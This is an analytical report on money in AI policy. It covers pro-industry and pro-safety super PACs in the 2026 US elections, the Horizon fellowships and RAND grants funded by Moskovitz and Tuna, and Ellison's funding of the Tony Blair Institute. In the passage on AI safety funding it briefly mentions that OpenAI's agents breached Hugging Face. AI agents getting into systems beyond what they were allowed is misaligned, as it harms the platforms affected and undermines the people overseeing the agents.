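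Neither network got quite what it wanted. Lasher had co-sponsored Bores's AI law and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on data centres. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, said it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. Leading the Future's election-night statement did not mention Bores by name. Carson called the result a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown how much money supporters of AI safety could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, dismissed this as spin.

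### Other races

Leading the Future spent the most in the general election on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. The committees American Mission and Building the Future together spent $4.8 million on the race, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Citation Needed counts $5.2 million, while figures of just over $2 million cover only one of the two committees. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Democrats were winning across the country, so the money may have helped Graham, but not enough to win.

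Public First had two notable successes, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written major state AI laws. It gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Jobs and Democracy spent about $600,000 against Rutinel's opponent, the Republican incumbent Gabe Evans, but Rutinel also benefited from the national swing to the Democrats. Both men were committed to regulating AI long before Public First helped them, so any AI bills they propose in Congress will be weak evidence that the money changed anyone's mind.

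The race that AI money is most likely to have decided may be a primary in North Carolina. Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly beat a progressive challenger in March after Public First spent $1.6 million supporting her. The result was close enough that the AI money could have changed it, but so could many other factors.

Leading the Future had mixed results in Illinois. It spent $1.4 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his primary, and $1.1 million supporting Melissa Bean, who won hers. Common Dreams notes that cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups also helped Bean.

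### Why win rates are a poor guide

Just after the election, NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future had backed were going to Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, so its final win rate must be between 85% and 90%, compared with 59% for Public First.

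These rates depend heavily on which candidates a group picks. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates in safe seats, who each have a 97% chance of winning, and eight in close races, who each have a 40% chance. If its money has no effect at all, it can expect this many wins:

(40 × 0.97) + (8 × 0.40) = 38.8 + 3.2 = 42

So a group that achieved nothing could report 42 wins out of 48. If its money instead raised the chance of winning each close race from 40% to 60%, the expected number of wins would rise only to 43.6. Luck alone would often change the total by that much, so you can't tell from the win rate whether the spending was useless or very effective.

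Leading the Future favoured likely winners. Only 31% of its general-election spending up to 26 October went to competitive races, and Graham's race accounted for most of that, according to HR NEWS (2026), which draws on The Intercept's analysis. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which cites WIRED. The two networks also backed some of the same candidates. Both supported Kevin Hern, already the front-runner in Oklahoma's Republican Senate primary, so a win for him would improve both networks' records.

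When a seat is open and one party always wins it, that party's primary decides who goes to Congress. Spending in that primary can matter a lot, but a tally of November winners doesn't show whether it did.

### Why the networks cut back before November

By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $27.4 million on primaries and $7.4 million on the general election. Public First had spent $23.3 million on primaries and $1.1 million on the general election.

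Leading the Future says it gets more for its money in primaries, where it can make candidates better known and influence their approach to AI policy. The Intercept says the group held back because it saw how much the public disliked data centres and AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Donors were also becoming nervous. Besides Brockman, the investor Ron Conway distanced himself from the group in October and said he would not give again.

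Leading the Future was not short of money. The network had $34 million on hand in its last report before the election, and $30 million afterwards, according to a Public First memo described in the Russian-language article *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026). Public hostility to AI can't fully explain why the network cut back, because Public First, whose cause was popular, cut back even more sharply. Public First's two party affiliates had only $1.3 million left between them at the end of September, so they may have spent most of their money on the primaries.

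### Deterrence

Spending in one race can also influence politicians in others. If 50 members of Congress drop their AI bills after watching a group attack one colleague, election filings will record $8 million of spending in the colleague's district and none in theirs. Leading the Future encouraged this fear when it promised to oppose candidates "across the country" who got in the industry's way. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future's message was that anyone who pushed for regulation without the industry's input would become a target, and Public First's was that such people could count on support.

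The threat may have worked at first. Early in 2026 Doug Calidas, of the AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said members of both parties were scared that the AI industry would repeat Fairshake's success. Calidas is not a neutral witness, because Carson co-founded the group.

Fear of the industry's money seems to have faded after the Bores race. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won a state Senate election after months of public defiance on AI safety. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now be much more afraid of voters than of the industry's money. Even some politicians who benefited from that money have ignored the donors' wishes. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds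 for governor of Florida, and he later endorsed state AI regulation.

All of this evidence comes from people who chose to speak up, but legislators who were deterred would mostly have stayed silent. A better test would compare how many AI bills legislators sponsored before and after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores. If the threat worked, sponsorship should have fallen among legislators who faced difficult primaries, relative to those who were retiring or had safe seats. Carson told CNBC that he had seen more AI bills, which suggests that deterrence was not overwhelming, but worries about powerful new models could have increased the number of bills even if some legislators were deterred.

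Leading the Future can get some of what it wants without frightening most of Congress, because a bill has to pass both houses and avoid a veto, and a small number of opponents can often block or weaken it. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. So the group has reason to support candidates who are going to win anyway, because they will be in office when it wants a meeting.

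## Who pays for the think tanks and fellowships that advise Washington on AI?

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the best-documented private funders of AI policy advice in Washington. Their money supports several think tanks and has paid the salaries of people working on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Technology companies and investors also fund think tanks and trade groups, but most of those groups don't have to name their donors, so nobody can say whether the companies and investors spend more than Moskovitz and Tuna.

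### Open Philanthropy's network

Moskovitz and Tuna give mostly on the advice of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created the year before. Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry about existential risk from AI, and critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention away from present harms such as bias.

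Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had left OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI. Current and former fellows also worked in the defence, homeland security and state departments, and for the House and Senate committees that handle technology.

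The extent of these fellows' influence is less clear. At least two attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 along with the heads of technology companies. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Heinrich's said that senior aides always supervised its fellow, and Young's said that its fellow had little to do with AI.

Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. That goes too far, because Horizon named its fellows and described their backgrounds on its website, which Politico used as a source. But a congressional aide who met a fellow might well not have known who funded Horizon.

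Open Philanthropy also gave money directly to research organisations. These are the main grants that Politico reported:

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55m | Before its launch in 2019 | Launching a technology think tank |
| CSET | $42m | 2021 | Further funding |
| Horizon fellowship | Nearly $3m | 2022 | The first group of fellows |
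| Center for AI Safety | $5.2m | Late 2022 | Grant to the group behind a 2023 letter on extinction risk |
| RAND | $5.5m | April 2023 | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | $10m | May 2023 | Research on biosecurity |

CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. RAND is a much larger research organisation that works mostly for the government, but its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both of its grants. Matheny had been CSET's founding director and then an adviser in the Biden White House. In September 2023 he also joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small body that oversees Anthropic. RAND said it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts and that Matheny had no financial interest in the company.

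In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the document was not yet final. The email is the investigation's clearest evidence of an attempt to shape a law, but Congress never passed a licensing requirement.

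### How a fellowship works

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the process for fellows starting work in 2027. Applicants answer written questions, give references, attend interviews and do a short paid work test. From January to March, Horizon trains those it selects part-time in how the federal government works and how to write policy memos. It then introduces them to dozens of policy experts at a weekend in Washington.

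In April and May the fellows look for a host. They choose which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most receive more than one offer. Once they start, the host directs their work and Horizon pays them.

A mid-career fellow earns $130,000 a year, plus up to $23,000 for benefits, professional development and moving costs. A Senate office can therefore get a year of an expert's time that would otherwise cost it about $150,000. Senior fellows earn at least $190,000. Junior fellows earn the equivalent of $78,000 a year and can work only at think tanks. More than 90% of former fellows have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government.

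Politico reports that a 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or the federal government. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told Politico that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. He also said that government offices should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them, and that he hoped such fellowships would one day be unnecessary.

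The record mostly supports Horizon on screening, with one exception. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global ...". But it also said candidates need not hold any particular worldview, and the wording about shared interests no longer appears on Horizon's page. Horizon can also attract like-minded people without rejecting anyone else. For example, effective altruism's opportunities board advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*.

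The fellows work for both parties, and some disagree with their funder. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. Some fellows have published essays criticising predictions of an AI apocalypse or opposing heavy regulation.

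The same article mentions Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act, the bill to give American buyers priority for chips. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Many effective altruists support export controls on chips, but so do national security hawks, and Banks could easily have introduced the bill without a fellow.

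### Who funds Horizon

Tax filings record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The largest grant, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both run donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants without being publicly named.

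Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna also give through donor-advised funds. They may therefore have provided anywhere from 39% to more than 80% of Horizon's recorded grants. Horizon says that it takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, and that its donors span the ideological spectrum. Outsiders can't check the claim about ideology without knowing who gave through the donor-advised funds.

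Horizon and Open Philanthropy both defended the fellowship by pointing to similar programmes run by TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. These are reasonable precedents, but they are not wholly separate from Horizon, which has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the association, according to Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*.

### RAND and Biden's executive order

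President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies developing powerful models to tell the government about their training and report safety test results. RAND helped write the order, though how much it contributed is disputed.

In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, collected the evidence in a letter to Matheny. According to the letter, RAND's spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico had reported a larger role, in which Alstott and others at RAND provided "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting rules. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting shortly before Biden signed the order that RAND's analyses had "informed" a coming executive action.

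Cruz also wrote that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate panel in September. Cruz is a hostile source, who in the same letter accused the administration of using AI rules to censor Americans, but anyone can check his claim against the testimony and the order, which are both public.

Even a perfect match would not prove that the recommendations came first. If Alstott was already helping with the order when he testified, he may have recommended measures to the Senate that the White House was already considering. The White House had obtained voluntary promises of safety testing from seven AI companies in July 2023, so it probably would have acted on testing without RAND. RAND more likely changed the details, such as which models companies had to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

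### The planned federal grant

The order also gave new work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement standards. On 2 November 2023, NIST officials told House Science Committee staff that the agency intended to give two outside groups AI safety research grants without any apparent competition. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a Politico report, identified one of the groups as RAND, citing an unnamed AI researcher and an unnamed policy professional at a large technology company.

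Six lawmakers from both parties complained to NIST in December about the lack of openness and competition. They cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of research without peer review. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

The House Science Committee had a Horizon AI fellow on its staff that autumn, but its chairman and senior Democrat both still signed the letter, so any advantage RAND had did not come from controlling the committee.

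### The Buchanan documents

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) used freedom-of-information records to show how Matheny staffed his White House team. Matheny worked at the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to hire Ben Buchanan, who had worked under him at CSET. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month.

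So taxpayers ultimately paid Buchanan, and the documents do not show a donor paying for a White House official. The link to Moskovitz is less direct. His foundation funded almost all of CSET's work, and he invested in Anthropic in 2021, around when Matheny and Buchanan entered government.

Buchanan went on to help design the restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China that began in 2022. Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration in 2025 asking it to keep export controls in place. This later support is poor evidence that the company had any role in creating the controls, especially since they also appealed to people who worried about China's military.

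Cruz had argued in 2024 that arrangements like this let large AI companies shape policy from the inside. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner, "I scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules", and said he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that a tie to CSET did not mean CSET's donors dictated anyone's opinions.

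### The conflict-of-interest claim

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funders have specific policy interests. He called the Horizon programme a case of the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description does not separate Moskovitz's financial interest in an AI company from his strong views about AI risk, which he would have held even if he had never invested.

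Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy had financial and personal links to AI companies. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, sat on Anthropic's board in 2023, though Open Philanthropy said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has since gone to work there, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017 but received no shares in return.

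Moskovitz said in 2023 that he would put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", Tuna told Forbes India. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million that November. The couple can no longer profit personally from it, but their philanthropy will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. The transfer also came too late to remove the conflict in 2023, when critics had only Moskovitz's promise to rely on.

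That dependence may grow as Anthropic's staff give away their wealth. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and one of the two main organisations likely to distribute the new money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". When the interview appeared in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still planning the stock market listings that would release most of this money.

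Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the value of frontier AI companies. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Redwood was one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after its agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Even an honest grantee could have to cut staff if AI shares crashed.

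It is also unclear which rules would have enriched Moskovitz. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic because few other companies could comply. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, argued that rules for frontier models would instead burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones building less dangerous systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called for licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

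The accusations returned in September 2026. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reported critics' claims of a coordinated campaign of AI "doomerism" and wrote that Coefficient was considering a $1 billion push on AI. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made a similar charge about Anthropic's allies. Groups that share donors may be coordinating, or the donors may have picked groups that already agreed.

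Some published totals are misleading. According to a report by the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, donors around Coefficient have spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's presentation of these figures deceptive. The largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving has gone to global health, including work on malaria, vitamin A deficiency and clean water. The report's narrower figure for candidates, advocacy groups and AI safety organisations is $611 million, about a tenth of what it says the donors have spent.

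### Think tanks and trade groups with technology money

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also helped to pay government staff. In 2022 Politico reported that his philanthropic initiative, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff and others while they worked in the White House science office (Winters, 2022, *Playing Both Sides*). Aidinoff later became the office's chief of staff. Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies, so Stretton's objection to the Horizon fellows applies at least as strongly to these payments.

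Most industry money leaves far fewer public records. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it has to list its grants, and anyone can inspect its tax filing, Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation*. ProPublica publishes data from these returns, one of which shows $7.9 billion in assets. A technology company that gives to a think tank from its ordinary budget doesn't have to list its grants, and the think tank can leave the company's name off the public version of its own tax return. Moskovitz's influence may therefore look larger than the industry's partly because his money is easier to trace.

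Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, lists its corporate partners without showing how much they pay, and says the partners have no vote on its positions. The American Edge Project, which argues that heavy regulation would help China overtake American technology companies, started with money from Facebook, now Meta. It does not have to disclose who funds it today.

The Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation of AI, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, don't have to name their donors either. The foundation is sceptical of regulation, but it has hosted Horizon fellows, whose salaries came from a fellowship that safety donors helped to create, so its funding can't be neatly assigned to one side of the debate.

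Like Build American AI, Innovation Council keeps its donors private. This newer advocacy group reportedly planned to spend $100 million helping Republicans in 2026. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found pages Innovation Council had taken offline, in which the group called worries about AI safety and job losses "hoaxes". The article says the AI industry is behind the group but also that there is no information about its donors, so readers can't check the claim.

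### Do grants change what think tanks conclude?

A donor can change a think tank's conclusions or pay for more work by people who already agree with the donor. The obvious way to tell which happened is to compare the think tank's positions before and after a grant. CSET and Horizon have no earlier positions to compare, because neither existed before Open Philanthropy funded it.

RAND was decades old when it received the grants. Matheny already took catastrophic risks seriously when he became its chief executive in 2022, and Alstott had shown his licensing plan to dozens of congressional staff by 19 April 2023, the month of the AI grant. Both probably held these views before RAND received the money, but the grants let it do much more work on AI and biosecurity.

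RAND said that its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. In January 2024 it published an experiment in which the chatbots of the time gave no measurable help to teams planning a biological attack, a result that did not suit a donor worried about AI-assisted bioweapons. One study can't show whether funders influence RAND's conclusions. A better test would compare its recommendations on AI over several years with those of a similar think tank that received no grant.

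Other evidence also suggests that donors choose people more than they change those people's minds. Levine said that Open Philanthropy funded many groups that didn't share its concerns about catastrophic risk, and CSET said that some of its researchers emphasised present harms. A donor's politics also don't reliably predict a recipient's. In *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, Lucas (2026) criticised the left-leaning money behind three groups that advise Anthropic on elections, but one of them is a centre-right think tank.

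Donors can affect policy without changing any analyst's mind. Suppose ten analysts in Washington work on AI, and five of them support licensing. If a donor pays for five more who already support it, the share in favour rises from half to two-thirds. A congressional aide who calls one of them at random is then more likely to hear the case for licensing.

Fellowships probably work this way too. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, reports in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow it interviewed said the programme had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge has an interest in Horizon looking effective, and the interviews concern the fellows' careers, not their opinions. But if the fellows are right, Horizon has changed who works in government.

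Horizon could help measure its fellows' effect on legislation. Since most fellows receive more than one offer, some congressional offices must have wanted a fellow and not gotten one. Researchers could compare the AI bills those offices later sponsored with the bills from offices that did get a fellow. This would exclude offices with no interest in AI, though the comparison could still be skewed if fellows choose the offices already most active on the subject.

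## What did Larry Ellison's money change at the Tony Blair Institute?

Larry Ellison's donations helped make the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) by far the largest think tank in Britain. Ellison founded Oracle, an American company that sells databases and cloud computing to governments. Many former employees say the money also turned the institute into a promoter of Oracle's products, but the institute denies this. Documents show that the institute had close access to British ministers and that the government took up some of its ideas, but not that the institute held those ideas because of Ellison.

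### How much Ellison gave

The investigative newsrooms Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale published a joint investigation of the institute in September 2025. Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin report in *Larry Ellison's £257m bet on Tony Blair* that Ellison's personal foundation has given or pledged at least £257 million since 2021.

Ellison gave the institute $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and has pledged another $218 million since. The total is $348 million, or about £257 million at the exchange rate of the time. The reporters worked it out from the institute's accounts and the financial filings of American nonprofits, including Ellison's foundation, according to Lighthouse Reports (2025). Pledges make up more than 60% of the total, and the published figures don't show how much of the pledged money has arrived.

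The institute grew quickly over the same period. These figures come from its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2023* (2024) and *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025). The 2022 amounts are calculated from the increases the institute reported a year later.

| Year | Turnover | Operating expenses | Average staff |
|---|---|---|---|
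| 2022 | $121.2m | $95.2m | 514 |
| 2023 | $145.3m | $152.7m | 719 |
| 2024 | $161.3m | $163m | 786 |

Lighthouse Reports says the institute had about 200 staff before the donations. The institute's highest salary rose from $400,000 in 2018 to $1.26 million in 2023, and it began recruiting from companies such as McKinsey and Meta.

The institute says Ellison is just one of many major funders, which is partly consistent with its accounts. Ellison's $130 million for 2021 to 2023 is slightly less than half of the institute's turnover for 2022 and 2023 alone, so it must be a smaller share of turnover over all three years. But a donor who gives that much would still be very hard to replace.

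No other general-policy think tank in Britain has money on this scale. Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research, two of the best known, each had an income of £4.3 million in 2023-24. TBI's turnover in 2023 was about £117 million, roughly 27 times as much as either. The comparison exaggerates TBI's advantage in British politics, because it spends much of its money advising foreign governments. Other British bodies that work on AI have different kinds of funders. The Ada Lovelace Institute, for example, which studies how AI affects society, gets its core funding from the Nuffield Foundation, an endowed charity that doesn't sell technology.

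### Research, consulting and lobbying

TBI is both a think tank and a consultancy. In 2023 it published more than 40 policy papers, commentaries and articles, and had more than 150 projects under way or recently finished in 36 countries. Its staff often worked alongside governments, which it calls clients. TBI says that by 2024 more than 90% of its active projects involved support "driven" by technology.

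TBI also lobbies the government. After the 2024 election Blair met Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and told him that there was "no other solution to productivity, no other route to growth" than AI. He also encouraged Kyle to meet the Ellison Institute of Technology, an Oxford research company that Ellison funds. TBI paid the salary of an employee who worked on the government's AI plan in DSIT, the technology department. Blair takes no salary from TBI, but he is its executive chairman and, as the company's only member, has ultimate control over it.

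This combination lets the institute recommend a technology in a report, urge a minister to adopt it and then help a government put it in place. A company that sells the technology could benefit from the last step. Oracle has earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022, according to figures from the procurement analysts Tussell, cited by Geoghegan and colleagues.

### What former staff say

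The reporters interviewed 29 current and former employees, most of whom would speak only anonymously. More than a dozen had advised or written recommendations for governments across nine countries in Africa and other poorer regions. One former senior adviser said that on technology policy, "Oracle and TBI are inseparable". Others said that Oracle employees scheduled meetings with them to look for business opportunities, and that Kenyan officials had heard so many pitches for Oracle that they joked about "Uncle Larry". A former senior employee called the institute "a branch of Larry Ellison" in a longer version of the story, Agência Pública's *Inside Tony Blair’s Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine*.

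One worry was vendor lock-in, where a customer finds it too costly to leave a supplier. A former employee said governments might accept Oracle cloud services that were free at first and then have to pay for them. Rwanda, where the institute has worked for more than 15 years, issued a tender in 2021 to replace Oracle systems because of their "very high cost". The tender shows that lock-in is a real risk, but not that the institute advised Rwanda to buy from Oracle.

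The evidence for the main claims varies a great deal:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Ellison's foundation gave $130m and pledged $218m | Accounts and US filings |
| Blair urged Kyle to embrace AI and meet Ellison's research company | Government documents released under freedom-of-information law |
| Kyle told officials to work with the institute on the national data library | Kyle's email to his team |
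| The institute saw "good reasons" to build NHS digital records on an Oracle system | Its own paper, August 2024 |
| Senior colleagues dismissed warnings about power supply and cybersecurity in African countries | Marvin Akuagwuagwu, a former data analyst, speaking on the record |
| Sections on risks started disappearing from draft reports | Two unnamed employees |
| Staff in Kenya mostly promoted Oracle technology | Unnamed former staff |
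| The institute and Oracle held early retreats at Ellison's properties | Unnamed former staff |

Documents support the claims about money and access, but the claims that Ellison's money changed the institute's advice rest mostly on anonymous sources. Employees have good reasons to stay anonymous when they criticise a powerful organisation, and their accounts are consistent. But unhappy people are more likely to talk to reporters, and the 29 who did are few compared with an average staff of 786, not counting former employees.

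The August 2024 paper is the clearest published case of the institute favouring Oracle. In it, the institute called a system run by Oracle's rival Palantir "a controversial option" that had been slow to make progress. An analyst with no connection to Oracle could have said the same, since privacy groups had opposed Palantir's work for the NHS. In a later paper, the institute recommended linking data from the NHS, the Department for Work and Pensions and the tax authority. All three are Oracle customers, but they also hold much of the state's data on people, so most plans for linking public data would probably include them.

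### Did the money come first?

If Ellison's money changed the institute's advice, the advice should differ before and after 2021. Geoghegan and colleagues report that the institute offered technology-related support to one in five of the countries it worked with in 2020 and to more than four in five in 2022. The institute's own figure for 2023 was lower, at 62%, even though Ellison was still giving. The pandemic may also explain some of the increase, because governments suddenly needed systems for tracking vaccines.

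The investigation found that in 2020, with Ethiopia on the brink of civil war, the institute was drafting an AI policy that called for self-driving cars there. It praised the country's "ideal terrain variations" for testing them. One author seemed to notice how odd this was and left a comment in the draft. Ellison's donations did not lead the institute to this idea, since they began in 2021.

Ellison may have chosen the institute because Blair already agreed with him. The two men have known each other since at least 2003, when they posed together at Downing Street to mark Ellison's gift of supplies to 40 schools. If he chose it for that reason, the donations, like Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND, would mainly have paid for more of the advice the recipient already wanted to give.

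### The institute's answers

A spokesperson said that TBI and Oracle are "two separate entities" and that the institute does not advocate for the commercial interests of Oracle or any other technology provider. The spokesperson said that the two collaborate on projects abroad to support some of the world's poorest countries. The institute also says that it is impartial when it helps governments with technology, that governments alone choose their suppliers, and that it stays out of their procurement.

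The former staff mostly describe promoting Oracle to officials. That could influence a government's choice long before it issues a tender, so the institute staying out of procurement doesn't fully answer their claims.

Benedict Macon-Cooney, the institute's chief policy strategist, said there was "no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced", meaning that the institute can use them only for particular purposes. Ringfencing could stop Ellison's money from paying directly for work on British policy. But if Ellison pays for projects in Africa that the institute would otherwise have funded itself, the institute can spend more of its other income in London. Geoghegan and colleagues quote no reply to the claim about deleted sections on risks. Neither Oracle nor Ellison's foundation commented.

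### The national data library

The national data library is a British government project to make public-sector data easier to find and use. Lighthouse Reports and its partners presented the library as a leading example of Ellison's influence. In February 2025, Blair interviewed Ellison at a summit in Dubai and asked what governments should do about AI. Ellison replied that countries should first "unify all of their data" so that an AI model could use it, and said that NHS data was too "fragmented". Two weeks later, the institute published a report on the library as part of *Governing in the Age of AI*. In it, Johnson and Refsum (2025) called the country's data infrastructure "fragmented and unfit for purpose".

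The resemblance looks much less suspicious in a longer timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early May 2024 | Onward, a Conservative think tank, proposes a "British Library for Data" |
| Late May 2024 | TBI proposes a National Data Trust for health data |
| June 2024 | Labour promises a national data library in its manifesto |
| January 2025 | The government includes the library in its AI Opportunities Action Plan |
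| February 2025 | Ellison speaks in Dubai; TBI publishes its report on the library |
| May 2025 | Kyle tells officials to work with TBI on the library |
| January 2026 | The government reports on five pilot projects |
| June 2026 | The government launches the library |

Forth (2025), a blogger who read 14 documents on the national data library, traces the idea to Onward's proposal. City AM's *What's in Labour's tech manifesto?* traced it to the same proposal when Kyle announced the plan before the election. Times Higher Education's *Goldacre warns Labour against 'monolithic' national data library* reports that by January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had said the library would open NHS records to big technology companies. Ellison made his remarks in Dubai later, so they can't have caused the proposal, Kyle's plan or Starmer's statement.

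They probably didn't cause the institute's report either. It was a joint project with another think tank, The Entrepreneurs Network, and Forth names Anastasia Bektimirova, who had co-written Onward's proposal, as a co-author. Eleven outsiders signed the foreword, including the chief executive of the Royal Statistical Society and a policy director at Google DeepMind. It would have been very hard to plan the report, write it and collect the signatures in two weeks.

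The report also differs from Ellison's proposal. Johnson and Refsum say the library "will not centralise data" and recommend a federated system, in which each department keeps its own data and the library provides secure links between them. In the longer term, they want the library to include data that identifies individuals, under strict safeguards, and to use the same personal identifiers across government. So they share Ellison's aim of making public data usable for AI, and Oracle could try to sell its products for a federated system too.

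The timeline doesn't rule out gradual influence. The institute wrote both its 2024 and its 2025 proposals after Ellison had begun giving, so neither shows what it would have proposed without his money. A proper test would examine what it published about public data before 2021. Many others had similar ideas, which helps the institute's case. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Data with Destiny* counts at least 18 reports and blogs about the library.

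### What the government did

Kyle's email is good evidence that the institute had access. He sent his officials "the initial scoping work from TBI" and told them to work with it. But the UK government's *National Data Library* (2026) names the institute as one of five bodies whose work officials considered, and the OECD says they consulted more than 200 organisations. None of the 11 outside experts listed in the UK government's *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026) came from TBI or Oracle.

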